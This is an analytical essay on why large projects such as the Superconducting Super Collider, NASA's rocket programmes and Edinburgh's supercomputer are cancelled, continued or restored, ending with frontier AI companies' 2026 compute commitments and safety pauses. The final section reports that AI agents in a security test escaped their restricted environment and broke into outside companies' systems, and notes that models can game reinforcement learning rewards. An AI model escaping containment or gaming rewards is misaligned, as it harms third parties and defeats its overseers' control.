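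Continuity did more for political support. Constellation lasted about five years before a new president tried to end it. The Space Launch System, ordered in 2010, has survived every change of president since and a proposal to retire it. Continuity matters because space programmes outlast presidencies, and NASA had a poor record of finishing replacements for the Shuttle. According to a chart from Rep. Posey's office, the agency spent more than $20 billion on cancelled development programmes in two decades. Members of Congress who remembered those failures had some reason to distrust another fresh start.

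That support also protected the rocket when its cost and delays might have led Congress to consider alternatives. Suppliers in many states stood to lose work, and by the 2020s contractors held large amounts of government equipment. NASA OIG's *Inspector General Examines Management of $26 Billion in Government Property* gives the value of the property allocated to contractors across six Artemis programmes. A competitor would have had to match at least some of that property or design a rocket that did not need it.

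Congress could maintain American human spaceflight without preserving the Shuttle's suppliers. It gave commercial crew vehicles much less money than the Space Launch System and Orion, and SpaceX began carrying astronauts to the space station in 2020, two years before the Space Launch System first flew. Reaching the station is much easier than sending people to the Moon, though, so a commercial Moon rocket might not have been ready sooner.

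The Augustine committee had included an option for a heavy commercial rocket, which it expected to lower operating costs but also to substantially reduce NASA's own ability to develop launchers. Nobody knows whether Congress would have funded that option for 12 years, through its own delays and with fewer jobs at stake in the states that had built the Shuttle. If Congress would not have, some of the extra cost of the Space Launch System was necessary to have a Moon programme at all.

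The 2026 cancellations suggest that an administration may have a better chance of dropping an expensive part of a flagship project if it leaves the rest in place. Although Congress had told NASA in 2015 to develop the more powerful upper stage, NASA stopped work on it and kept the basic rocket and Orion. Contractors complained, but they still had a programme to work on.

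## The Superconducting Super Collider, cancelled and not revived

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the United States began building in Texas and abandoned in October 1993. By then the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion, and workers had dug nearly 15 miles (24 kilometres) of tunnel. No American government has tried to restart the collider, whereas Congress replaced NASA's Constellation programme with a similar one within a year of President Obama's decision to end it.

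### What the machine was for

The collider would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, a town south of Dallas. Four smaller accelerators would first have brought the protons up to speed. Superconducting magnets, which carry current without losing energy when extremely cold, would have steered the beams. The protons would have collided where the beams crossed, at 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), more than 20 times the energy of the best American machine, the Tevatron at Fermilab, near Chicago.

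Such collisions can create particles that ordinary matter does not contain. Physicists most wanted to find the Higgs boson, which their theory needed to explain why other particles have mass. They did not know how heavy it was, so they asked for a machine that could search a wide range of masses. They also wanted to overtake CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. The historian Daniel Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC* (1995), quotes Leon Lederman, the director of Fermilab, hoping the collider would restore American "national pride and technological self-confidence".

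President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987. More than half the states took steps to compete for the site, and Texas won in November 1988 after offering $1 billion towards the cost.

### How the estimate doubled

These were the government's estimates, in the dollars of the years in which it expected to spend them:

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | 1996 |
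| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion | Late 2002 |

The first cost increase came largely from the design. In late 1989 physicists realised they needed about $2 billion more to be confident of reaching the intended collision rate. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the SLAC laboratory in California, suggested saving hundreds of millions of dollars by reducing the energy to 35 TeV. Most of his colleagues refused. The historian Michael Riordan, in *A bridge too far* (2016), writes that they had a political reason as well as a scientific one. CERN was planning a smaller proton collider, and a less powerful American machine would have invited Congress to ask why the United States did not simply join CERN.

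The second increase had little to do with construction. Victor Rezendes of GAO explained it in his testimony, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993). The Department of Energy had left about $1.2 billion out of its estimate, including $543 million for the detectors that would record the collisions. It said it had always left such costs out of its estimates for accelerators. President Clinton's first budget then spread the work over another three years, which lowered the annual cost but added at least $1.6 billion to the total.

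Spreading the work out also meant that Congress could keep paying indefinitely without getting much closer to a working machine. The laboratory had calculated that it could never finish on $550 million a year, because overheads and inflation would eventually absorb most of the money. Clinton's plan provided $551 million for 1995 and only slightly more in each of the next two years, followed by a large increase that Congress had not promised. A department official objected that managers could reorganise the work to fit a smaller budget, though the department's project director accepted that this would help only up to a point.

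### How Congress ended it

In April 1992, GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* predicted that funding would become more likely to continue as the investment grew, even if costs rose and foreign governments contributed nothing. Two months later the House voted 232–181 to end the project, and only the Senate saved it.

The House voted against the collider again on 24 June 1993, by 280–150. The Senate voted 57–42 to keep it. Supporters then controlled the negotiations over the final bill, excluded the leading critics and restored the full $640 million. On 19 October the House rejected that version by 282–143, and the senators gave way. The American Institute of Physics, in *Looking Back* (1993), thought supporters might have lost their last chance of a compromise by insisting on full funding.

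Some House members argued for finishing the collider. Norman Mineta of California warned that abandoning it would damage the government's credibility with other countries and its own scientists, according to AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). This argument persuaded few of the new members. One Democratic leader said they felt no commitment to the collider "no matter whether you pumped $2 billion into that tunnel or not", as AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding* (1993) reports.

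Under the decision rule, the $2 billion already spent gave Congress little reason to finish the collider. Finishing would have cost at least another $9 billion, while officials in October 1993 thought that closing the project might cost about $1.1 billion, including a settlement with Texas. If the half-built machine had no other use, finishing was the better choice only if the completed collider would be worth about $8 billion or more. Nobody could reliably price the discovery of a particle, so Congress could reasonably have decided either way.

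Heavy past spending therefore does not guarantee that a project will survive. But the collider was only about a fifth complete, while the imaginary aircraft in the best-known sunk-cost experiment was 90 per cent complete. Congress might have found a nearly finished collider much harder to abandon. Congress could also end the project by withholding the next year's money, as it had done with the American supersonic airliner.

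### The space station vote

On 23 June 1993, the House voted 216–215 to keep NASA's planned space station. The next day it voted against the collider, which at least 66 of the station's supporters did not support.

| | Collider | Space station |
|---|---|---|
| Spent by mid-1993 | About $2 billion, including Texas's share | Several billion dollars, with nothing yet in orbit |
| Estimated cost | $5.3 billion in 1987; more than $11 billion in 1993 | $8 billion in 1984; more than $31 billion before a redesign, then about $25 billion |
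| Main contracts | Mostly in five states, with Texas receiving the most | Large contractors in several states, including Alabama, Florida, Texas and California |
| Foreign partners | Small contributions, mainly from India | Canada, Japan and Europe since 1988; Russia joined later in 1993 |
| Purpose after the Cold War | Basic physics and American scientific leadership | Human spaceflight, the aerospace industry and international cooperation |

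The space station's cost estimate had grown even more than the collider's, so rising costs cannot explain why the House treated the two projects differently. GAO's *Program Instability and Cost Growth Continue Pending Redesign* (1993) put the cost of the earlier station design at $43 billion, compared with NASA's figure of $31.3 billion.

The budget deficit and the 113 or so new members elected to cut spending made both the collider and the space station vulnerable. A year earlier the House had supported the station by 237–181. New members voted against the collider by almost three to one, but Kevles notes that returning members also opposed it, by 200 to 111.

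Jobs are a better explanation. Two of the station's three main contractors were in southern California and held contracts worth more than $6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). Sixty other Californian companies employed more than 4,000 people on the station. Collider money had funded research in about 30 states, but most of the large contracts went to Texas, California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York. Jim Slattery, the Kansas Democrat who led the opposition with the New York Republican Sherwood Boehlert, argued that most states would pay far more for the collider than they received. But local jobs did not always win votes. Eighteen of California's 52 representatives voted to end the station, including one who said that many of his constituents worked on it.

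Foreign partners affected both how much the United States would have to spend to finish a project and how hard the project was to cancel. Canada, Japan and Europe were building their own parts of the space station, so cancelling it would have broken promises to allies who had already spent heavily. The collider had almost no foreign partners. GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) reports that the Department of Energy wanted $1.7 billion from abroad but had received only about $15 million by the autumn of 1992. Japan would have had to provide most of the money, but it promised nothing.

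Riordan blames this partly on how Reagan had presented the project. Reagan launched it to restore American leadership in physics, so other countries would have joined as junior partners. In early 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. White House advisers opposed the letter, partly because the request might suggest that the collider mattered more than Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent it.

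Kevles gives less weight to the missing foreign money. He observes that Congress wanted other countries to pay but did not want to share the jobs or the technology with them. In his view, the collider lacked both a strong national purpose and enough local support. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding it if the United States still faced a scientific rival like the Soviet Union and the project would improve national security. The space station's scientific case was also weak, but its supporters could argue that cancelling it would end American human spaceflight.

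The White House also worked harder for the station. Vice President Al Gore lobbied members at the Capitol, and NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, said he made more than 100 calls in the 36 hours before the vote. Clinton had asked NASA to redesign the station to make it cheaper, whereas his budget made the collider more expensive. A single changed vote would have defeated the station, so the lobbying may have saved it. A similar effort probably could not have saved the collider, which lost by 130 votes.

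The two projects differed in so many ways that the June votes cannot show which difference mattered most, but the collider's earlier history helps a little. In 1989 the House had voted 331–92 to build it, even though Texas had already won the site and no large foreign contribution had arrived. Since then the price had risen, a recession had begun, Congress had capped research spending and the Soviet Union had collapsed. These changes probably explain why the collider lost so much support, while jobs and foreign partners help explain why the station lost less.

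### The advantage of an existing tunnel

CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in a 27-kilometre tunnel it had dug for an earlier machine. *FCC-ee* (2019), which argues for another CERN collider, says the LHC would probably never have happened without that tunnel. Path dependence helped the LHC, because the existing tunnel made it cheaper and easier to approve.

The American collider needed a new laboratory in open country. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that building near Fermilab would have saved about $2 billion in infrastructure and experienced staff. But Riordan accepts that officials could not have given such a valuable project to one state without a competition. He thinks a much smaller machine at Fermilab would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson.

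The LHC had serious cost overruns too. Its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. CERN's member governments dealt with such problems in a council that usually worked by consensus, and the project did not depend on an annual vote in Congress. CERN had also secured money from more than 20 countries before construction began.

### What was left in Texas

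Congress provided $640 million to close the project, the same amount that the rejected bill had provided to continue it. By March 1994 the estimated closing cost had fallen to $568 million, excluding a $539 million refund that Texas was demanding. Officials saved money by letting the tunnel fill with water instead of refilling it with earth.

GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) describes two small contracts that the Department of Energy allowed to continue. One needed another $544,000 to finish, but ending it would have cost about $632,000. The other needed $5,000 to finish and $10,000 to end. Officials compared these costs for each contract separately, and finished these two while shutting down the rest of the project.

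The site proved hard to reuse. Texas considered a centre for superconductivity, a computing centre and a cancer treatment facility. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) still described data storage as a possible future use, and the tunnel was empty when Robinson (2015) reviewed a history of the project in *The great high-energy write-off*. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, by contrast, later built another collider in the tunnel of ISABELLE, an unfinished collider that the government cancelled in 1983. Brookhaven was still operating and had physicists who needed a new project, whereas the Texas laboratory closed when its collider was cancelled.

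The project's research was easier to reuse than its tunnel. *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020) credits magnet research done for several cancelled machines, including ISABELLE and the Texas collider, with helping to reduce the cost of later ones.

### Careers and the move to CERN

The department planned severance payments for about 2,600 people. Many young physicists were already struggling to find work, because defence cuts and the recession had reduced opportunities since about 1990. Hundreds of people applied for a single university post, and some theorists left for Wall Street. The cancellation made this worse, but Kevles's account does not show by how much. A decade later, one particle physicist said that graduate students were still "staying away in droves".

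Joining CERN's LHC had been an option from the start, and the Congressional Budget Office had discussed it in *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988). In 1994 a government advisory panel recommended that the United States take a significant part in the project, and Boehlert, who had helped end the Texas collider, welcomed the idea. According to *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018), the Department of Energy recommended in 1997 that the United States spend more than $531 million on the LHC. That was slightly less than the estimated cost of closing the Texas site.

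The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012. The Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom's Breadth of Discovering the God Particle* claims that the Super Collider would have found it 10 or even 15 years earlier. On the 1993 schedule, however, the collider would not have been ready until late 2002, so even without further delays it could not have found the boson a full ten years earlier.

### Later American plans

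The collider's cancellation has limited later choices. The United States closed the Tevatron in 2011 without a successor, so American physicists who wanted the highest energies had to work on the LHC at CERN. The experts who might have restarted the Texas project had dispersed, and physicists were already using the LHC to look for the Higgs boson. Nuclear fuel reprocessing was easier to revive because used fuel still had to go somewhere.

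The cost of the Texas collider also became a warning. In *High Energy Colliding Beams; What Is Their Future?* (2014), Burton Richter, a former director of SLAC, discussed a proposed international electron collider, which its designers had estimated would cost $6.6 billion plus 24 million hours of labour. Richter calculated that the total would be $16 billion to $20 billion under American accounting methods. He noted that this was about the same, after inflation, as the cost of the Texas collider when Congress stopped it.

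CERN's supporters draw a different lesson and want to dig a larger tunnel for an electron collider, then reuse it for a proton machine, as CERN did before. *FCC-ee* suggests that the Texas project might have fared better if it too had been able to reuse an existing tunnel.

Some physicists still want to build a similar machine. *The Quest for Understanding* (2024) proposes an "Upgraded" Superconducting Super Collider that would use magnets based on those of the LHC and cost about $10 billion to $20 billion. The proposal is not a government plan, and the paper recommends that regions with existing infrastructure prioritize developing stronger magnets.

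In 2025 a National Academies committee recommended that the United States host the world's most powerful collider again, around the middle of the century. It favoured a machine that would collide muons, heavier relatives of electrons. Because nobody has built one, the committee called for a research programme and a smaller demonstration machine first.

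## Edinburgh's national supercomputer, cancelled in 2024 and restored in 2025

The University of Edinburgh has hosted Britain's national supercomputers for more than 30 years. In October 2023 the Conservative government named it the preferred site for a much faster machine. A new Labour government withdrew the money in August 2024, then promised most of it again ten months later. Edinburgh still had its staff, its site and a building it had put up before the government approved the new machine, whereas the Texas collider's laboratory had closed and its experts had dispersed by the time anyone might have restarted that project.

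### Was there any money to cancel?

In March 2023 an independent panel recommended that Britain build an exascale computer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026. The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, then announced about £900 million for that computer and for the AI Research Resource, a separate group of public machines for AI research. The funding was "subject to the usual business case processes", according to *UK Exascale comes a big step closer* (2023) by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. Ministers must approve a business case, which sets out a project's costs and benefits, before the main spending begins.

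UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, hoped to invite bids for the hardware on 30 April 2024, but UKRI (2023) warned suppliers that this date depended on approval of the business case. On 25 July, three weeks after Labour won the election, a minister said the project was still waiting for approval, as Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024) records.

About a week later the government withdrew £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. It kept another £300 million for the AI machines because that funding was already in place, The Herald reported.

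Peter Kyle, the science secretary, denied that he had cut anything. According to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), he told a House of Lords committee in November 2024 that the project "did not exist in the first place" because the Treasury had never allocated money for it. He could have taken the money from the rest of his budget, asked the Treasury to find it, or gone on acting as though it existed.

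Andrew Griffith, his Conservative opponent, had given MPs a different account two months earlier. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Dawn Butler and Andrew Griffith* (2024), he said the previous science secretary had written to UKRI's chief executive to make the computer a priority, and that UKRI could pay for it out of nearly £9 billion a year.

Both accounts can be true, since Kyle was talking about new money from the Treasury and Griffith about an organisation that could reallocate its own budget. But Kyle's account is better supported on whether anyone had secured the money. John Womersley, an adviser to the university, said people in Edinburgh "knew this wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead (Times Higher Education, *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’*, 2024). The Times Higher Education opinion article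 *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* attacked the government's record on computing but also called the earlier plans "a hallucination".

The lack of approval also kept the cost of cancelling low, because UKRI could hardly have signed a hardware contract before getting approval. Britain also had no treaty partner to compensate, unlike with Concorde.

### The cancelled and restored machines

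On 11 June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh. Ministers had not yet decided its size, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. When building work began a year later, the plan was again for an exascale machine, about 50 times as powerful as the existing national computer, ARCHER2. Ministers had made the same comparison in 2023.

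| | Cancelled project | Restored project |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | £800 million | Up to £750 million |
| Hardware budget before VAT | £296 million to £348 million | £250 million to £275 million |
| Speed | A quarter of exascale at first, full exascale later | At least exascale |
| Ownership and operation | UKRI to buy it, EPCC to run it | UKRI to own it, EPCC to run it |
| Main stated purposes | AI safety research, new drugs, clean energy | Replacing ARCHER2, scientific simulation, some AI |
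| Expected in service | First phase by December 2025, the rest in 2026 | Early 2027, later changed to early 2028 |

Excluding VAT, the new hardware budget is about 16 to 21 per cent lower than the 2023 one. UKRI (2025) gave a range of £300 million to £330 million including VAT, which is almost the same as the published 2023 range, but the 2023 range excluded VAT. The new machine need not be slower, because UKRI is buying later and a given amount of computing power usually becomes cheaper over time. Neither range covers the building, electricity or staff.

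The new project also puts the whole machine in Edinburgh at once, whereas in 2023 the university was only the preferred site for the first phase.

In July 2026, UKRI decided that national security considerations exempted the hardware contract from the usual procurement law and dropped the process it had been discussing with suppliers, according to a record published by the Cabinet Office (2026). EPCC says a procurement began at the end of that month and expects to know the winner in early 2027. Until then, the machine's final specification and price are unknown.

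### A research computer that can also run AI

Most of the work EPCC describes for the new machine is simulation, such as modelling heatwaves, blood flow through the heart or airflow around an aircraft. The machine will rely on graphics processors, which suit both simulation and AI.

The government's main plan for public AI computing is separate from the Edinburgh project. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), ministers promised more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. AI exaflops are not comparable with Edinburgh's one exaflop, because AI systems can use less precise arithmetic, which computers do much faster.

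The Roadmap's plans for allocating the AI Research Resource also guarantee computing time for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. In 2023 Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, listed AI safety first among the uses for the Edinburgh machine, according to PublicTechnology's *Government picks Edinburgh to house UK’s top supercomputer* (2023).

Researchers from many universities and companies will share the Edinburgh computer. EPCC's job is to run it for them rather than to develop leading AI models of its own, so Edinburgh is not getting a frontier AI laboratory. LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the new computing power would help with "training more powerful AI systems". Researchers may well train models on it, but it will have 24 megawatts of power, far less than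 the 500 megawatts or more that the government wants at each private AI site.

### The £31 million building

News reports in August 2024 said the university had put up a £31 million building for a computer that would no longer arrive. Most of that sum probably consists of the £20 million EPCC had spent by May 2023 on a room called Computer Room 4 and the £9 million it had spent by then on a larger power supply for the room.

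The new wing, which the university said it had purpose-built, had a use even without the exascale machine. EPCC added the wing in December 2020 to support a regional data service, almost three years before the government chose Edinburgh, according to a history of the site in EPCC's newsletter (EPCC (2026)). EPCC was also preparing the site for an exascale computer at the time.

The restored project is reusing the room. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that builders are extending the room's capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts and completed the steel frame in September 2026. EPCC had always expected to add power and cooling for a full exascale machine, but in 2023 it said the room could take the first phase immediately. UKRI is now installing the whole computer at once, so the machine has to wait for the extension.

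Unlike the cautious investors in William Walker's account of entrapment, the University of Edinburgh invested before it had a firm commitment. The £31 million it had already spent on the building did not stop the government from withdrawing. That was only about 4 per cent of the £800 million budget. But the building made it easier for ministers to return to the same site.

### Why ministers changed their minds

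Edinburgh's building and expertise help explain why the government chose the same university again, but not why it changed its mind, because it already knew about both when it cancelled the project in August 2024.

But the need to replace the existing machines was becoming more urgent. In May 2025 EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, said that the government had extended ARCHER2's life to November 2026 but that there was no news of the exascale project, according to his slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology (2025). The Roadmap warned that July that most public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Cancelling the project had left this problem to get worse, as happened with America's used nuclear fuel.

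The university's principal also sought an urgent meeting with Kyle, and Scottish Financial Review (2024) called the threat to the computer a blow to Scottish finance. Early in 2025 Tracy Gilbert, a Labour MP from Edinburgh, asked Kyle to bring the project forward within six months (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*). Reeves restored the money within that time and presented it as an investment in "Scotland's renewal".

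Kyle plainly felt the political damage, since he complained to the Lords committee about having to apologise for his predecessors' promises, but it is harder to show that this changed the decision. On 14 May 2025 he was still telling MPs that "the money never existed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025). His statement is weak evidence either way, because ministers rarely reveal spending decisions before the chancellor does.

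The government came to value AI computing more highly, withdrawing £500 million from the AI Research Resource in 2024 but promising it more than £1 billion in 2025. This change explains less well why ministers restored the Edinburgh computer, whose main job is still simulation. In August 2024 an unnamed government source had told the Financial Times that the computer made "little strategic sense" because it was meant for simulation rather than AI, The Herald reported. Lord Vallance, a science minister, reminded peers in July 2025 that exascale computing "is not necessarily for AI" (Parallel Parliament's *University of Edinburgh* (2025)). If ministers had wanted only AI computing, they could have given the whole £750 million to the AI Research Resource.

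The budget timetable best explains when the government reversed its decision. Kyle said in 2024 that he had no Treasury money and that his future plans would be fully funded. In June 2025 the Treasury set departments' budgets for the next few years, which gave him a chance to get the money. The need to replace ARCHER2 seems the most likely reason the project beat other claims on the budget, with enthusiasm for AI and pressure from Scotland helping its case.

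The case shows little sign of the sunk-cost effect. Ministers dropped the project even though the university had already built facilities for it, and they did not mention the £31 million when they announced its return.

The business cases for the two projects would be better evidence than speeches, particularly if they compared Edinburgh with smaller machines or another site. In September 2024 an MP asked whether the government had estimated the computer's costs and benefits, and the minister's reply contained no figure. The consultancy London Economics has estimated that ARCHER2 produced £8 for every £1 invested, according to ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University*. However, an average return on the old machine does not show how much a machine 50 times as powerful would add. Womersley regretted the cancellation but warned against spending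 too much on the largest computers, arguing that ten times as many research problems need only a tenth of the power.

### How much time Britain lost

The government withheld its support for about ten months, but procurement started 27 months late. UKRI had planned to invite bids at the end of April 2024, and procurement began at the end of July 2026. About three months of the delay came before the cancellation, ten while it was in force, and nearly 14 after the government restored the funding.

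UKRI spent some of the last 14 months on work it had already begun, such as consulting suppliers and seeking approval for a business case. If the original project would otherwise have gone ahead, the interruption therefore delayed it by between ten months and two years.

EPCC had expected full exascale computing in 2026 and now expects it in the first quarter of 2028. Both the original and the restored projects also slipped for reasons other than the cancellation. The original project's first phase had moved from 2024 to December 2025 before Labour took office. When ministers published the Roadmap, the restored machine was due in early 2027.

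Nobody can know when the original machine would have arrived, if at all. If the Treasury was never going to pay for it, Labour's decision only ended the wait. There is also no record of the research that people did not attempt because they lacked a suitable computer. According to Parsons, the delay had one benefit, which was to give researchers time to adapt more of their software to graphics processors.

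ARCHER2's users also face a gap in service, because UKRI set its closure for November 2026, more than a year before its replacement is due. Parsons called the decision inexplicable. UKRI has put £76 million into four smaller national machines, including one at Edinburgh, and expected at least two to open in summer 2026, according to Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*. These machines should help some of ARCHER2's users, but the largest simulations may have to wait for the new computer or move abroad.

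## Frontier AI in 2026, its commitments and its pauses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the programmes that build them. Private companies pay for most of this work, whereas governments paid for most of the earlier projects. In 2026 the two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, made large new commitments to computing and data centres. Both also halted some training for safety reasons, which helps show how free they still were to stop.

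### Money spent and money promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It spent $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The two figures add up to a sunk cost of about $16 billion over 18 months.

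Anthropic listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in an amended filing in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and about half the total falls due before the end of 2030.

Anthropic could still avoid some of this spending, but its firmest commitments are to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computing capacity. It pays only as the providers deliver that capacity, so a delay on their side would postpone the payments.

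Anthropic's contract with SpaceX was much easier to leave. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, but either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At the full monthly rate, the notice period would have cost about $3.75 billion. By October Anthropic had expanded its agreements with SpaceX's AI business to as much as $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

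*Anthropic's IPO filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier draft of the filing, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80 per cent of that spending could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. The proportion may differ for contracts Anthropic has signed or changed since.

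The cloud contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for computers, but not to train new models on them. It would owe the providers the same amount whether it paused a training run or continued, so the bill is as irrelevant to that decision as a sunk cost.

A long pause could threaten Anthropic's ability to pay for its computing deals if it drove customers to a rival. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives, more than twice its annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic warned investors that slow growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

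A short pause would cost much less. Anthropic used an estimated $5.9 billion or more of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. Stopping all of that for two weeks would have left about $460 million of computing idle, less than 3 per cent of its revenue for the half-year. This figure leaves out any sales lost because the next model came late, and the cost will rise as new capacity arrives.

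### Investors and new data centres

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. Those holdings would cover the $70.7 billion due in the following year, but not the total due up to 2030. The company will need much more revenue, or more money from investors and lenders.

Investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said the company was asking them to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the AI's abilities could outpace safety. Shareholders will have little formal power to overrule a pause, because the founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. But shareholders can refuse to provide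 more money.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, postponed its own share sale until 2027 and so has disclosed less about its contracts. In November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI had also joined a data-centre project in Ohio with a planned capacity of about 8 gigawatts, more than 300 times the power planned for Edinburgh's national supercomputer. It expects the project to support 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. OpenAI announced this in an August newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, which also covered its decision to slow some training. It was therefore adding to its long-term commitments, and to the number of people who would lose out if they were cancelled, while slowing some of its current work.

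### Reusing and reselling the computers

The chips that train a model can also run it for customers. Anthropic treats its computing capacity as a single pool and says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. If it pauses a training run, it can use many of those machines to serve customers or run safety tests. As long as demand exceeds supply, the computers have a high salvage value within the company.

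The value of an AI developer's chips to other companies is less certain. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* describes a reported deal to borrow about $36 billion, which a separate company would use to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. The paper could not confirm that the deal had closed. To protect the safer part of the debt, the chip company Broadcom would support the chips' residual value, meaning what they are worth when the lease ends. Lenders who were confident of a good resale price would have less need for that support.

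The price would also depend on why the chips were for sale. If Anthropic alone had too many, it could probably find a rival that was short of them, but if the whole industry slowed down, there would be many sellers and few buyers. A coordinated pause would protect each company from losing ground to its rivals, but could reduce the salvage value of everyone's equipment.

Chips lose value as faster ones appear, while buildings and power connections can serve several generations of computers. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Another data centre might use those connections if Anthropic left, but a remote site with a very large power supply may have few other uses.

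### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change had no end date and did not stop any work.

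In an essay that June, Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would change who was in front and might let less careful developers catch up. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and each could check on the others. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses the essay.

This argument doesn't depend on past spending, and a new company with the same rivals could make it too. Anthropic dropped the pledge before it made its $110 billion agreement with Amazon in April and its first deal with SpaceX in May, so those contracts cannot have forced the change. The company may already have been planning to buy more computing, however.

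Competition is still a convenient argument for a company that wants to continue. Felstead notes that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors, which gives all of them a reason to keep going. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in its share filing that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up the development of better AI. That made a pause by Anthropic alone look commercially dangerous as well as ineffective.

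### What the companies stopped

These were the main decisions to halt work or withhold a model:

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Other research and customer products |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
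| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Training in other environments |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests using AI agents |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Work on later GPT-6 models |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. It can be risky when the tasks involve running code or using the internet, because the model may find an unintended way to score well.

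On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model trained to work on long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. That month OpenAI also discovered that agents in a security test had escaped their restricted environment and broken into outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

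OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research tasks that could run code or reach the internet, and soon restored a limited version. It also paused training for two weeks, which gave its engineers time to isolate the systems better and extend monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down. Early evidence suggested that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety rules.

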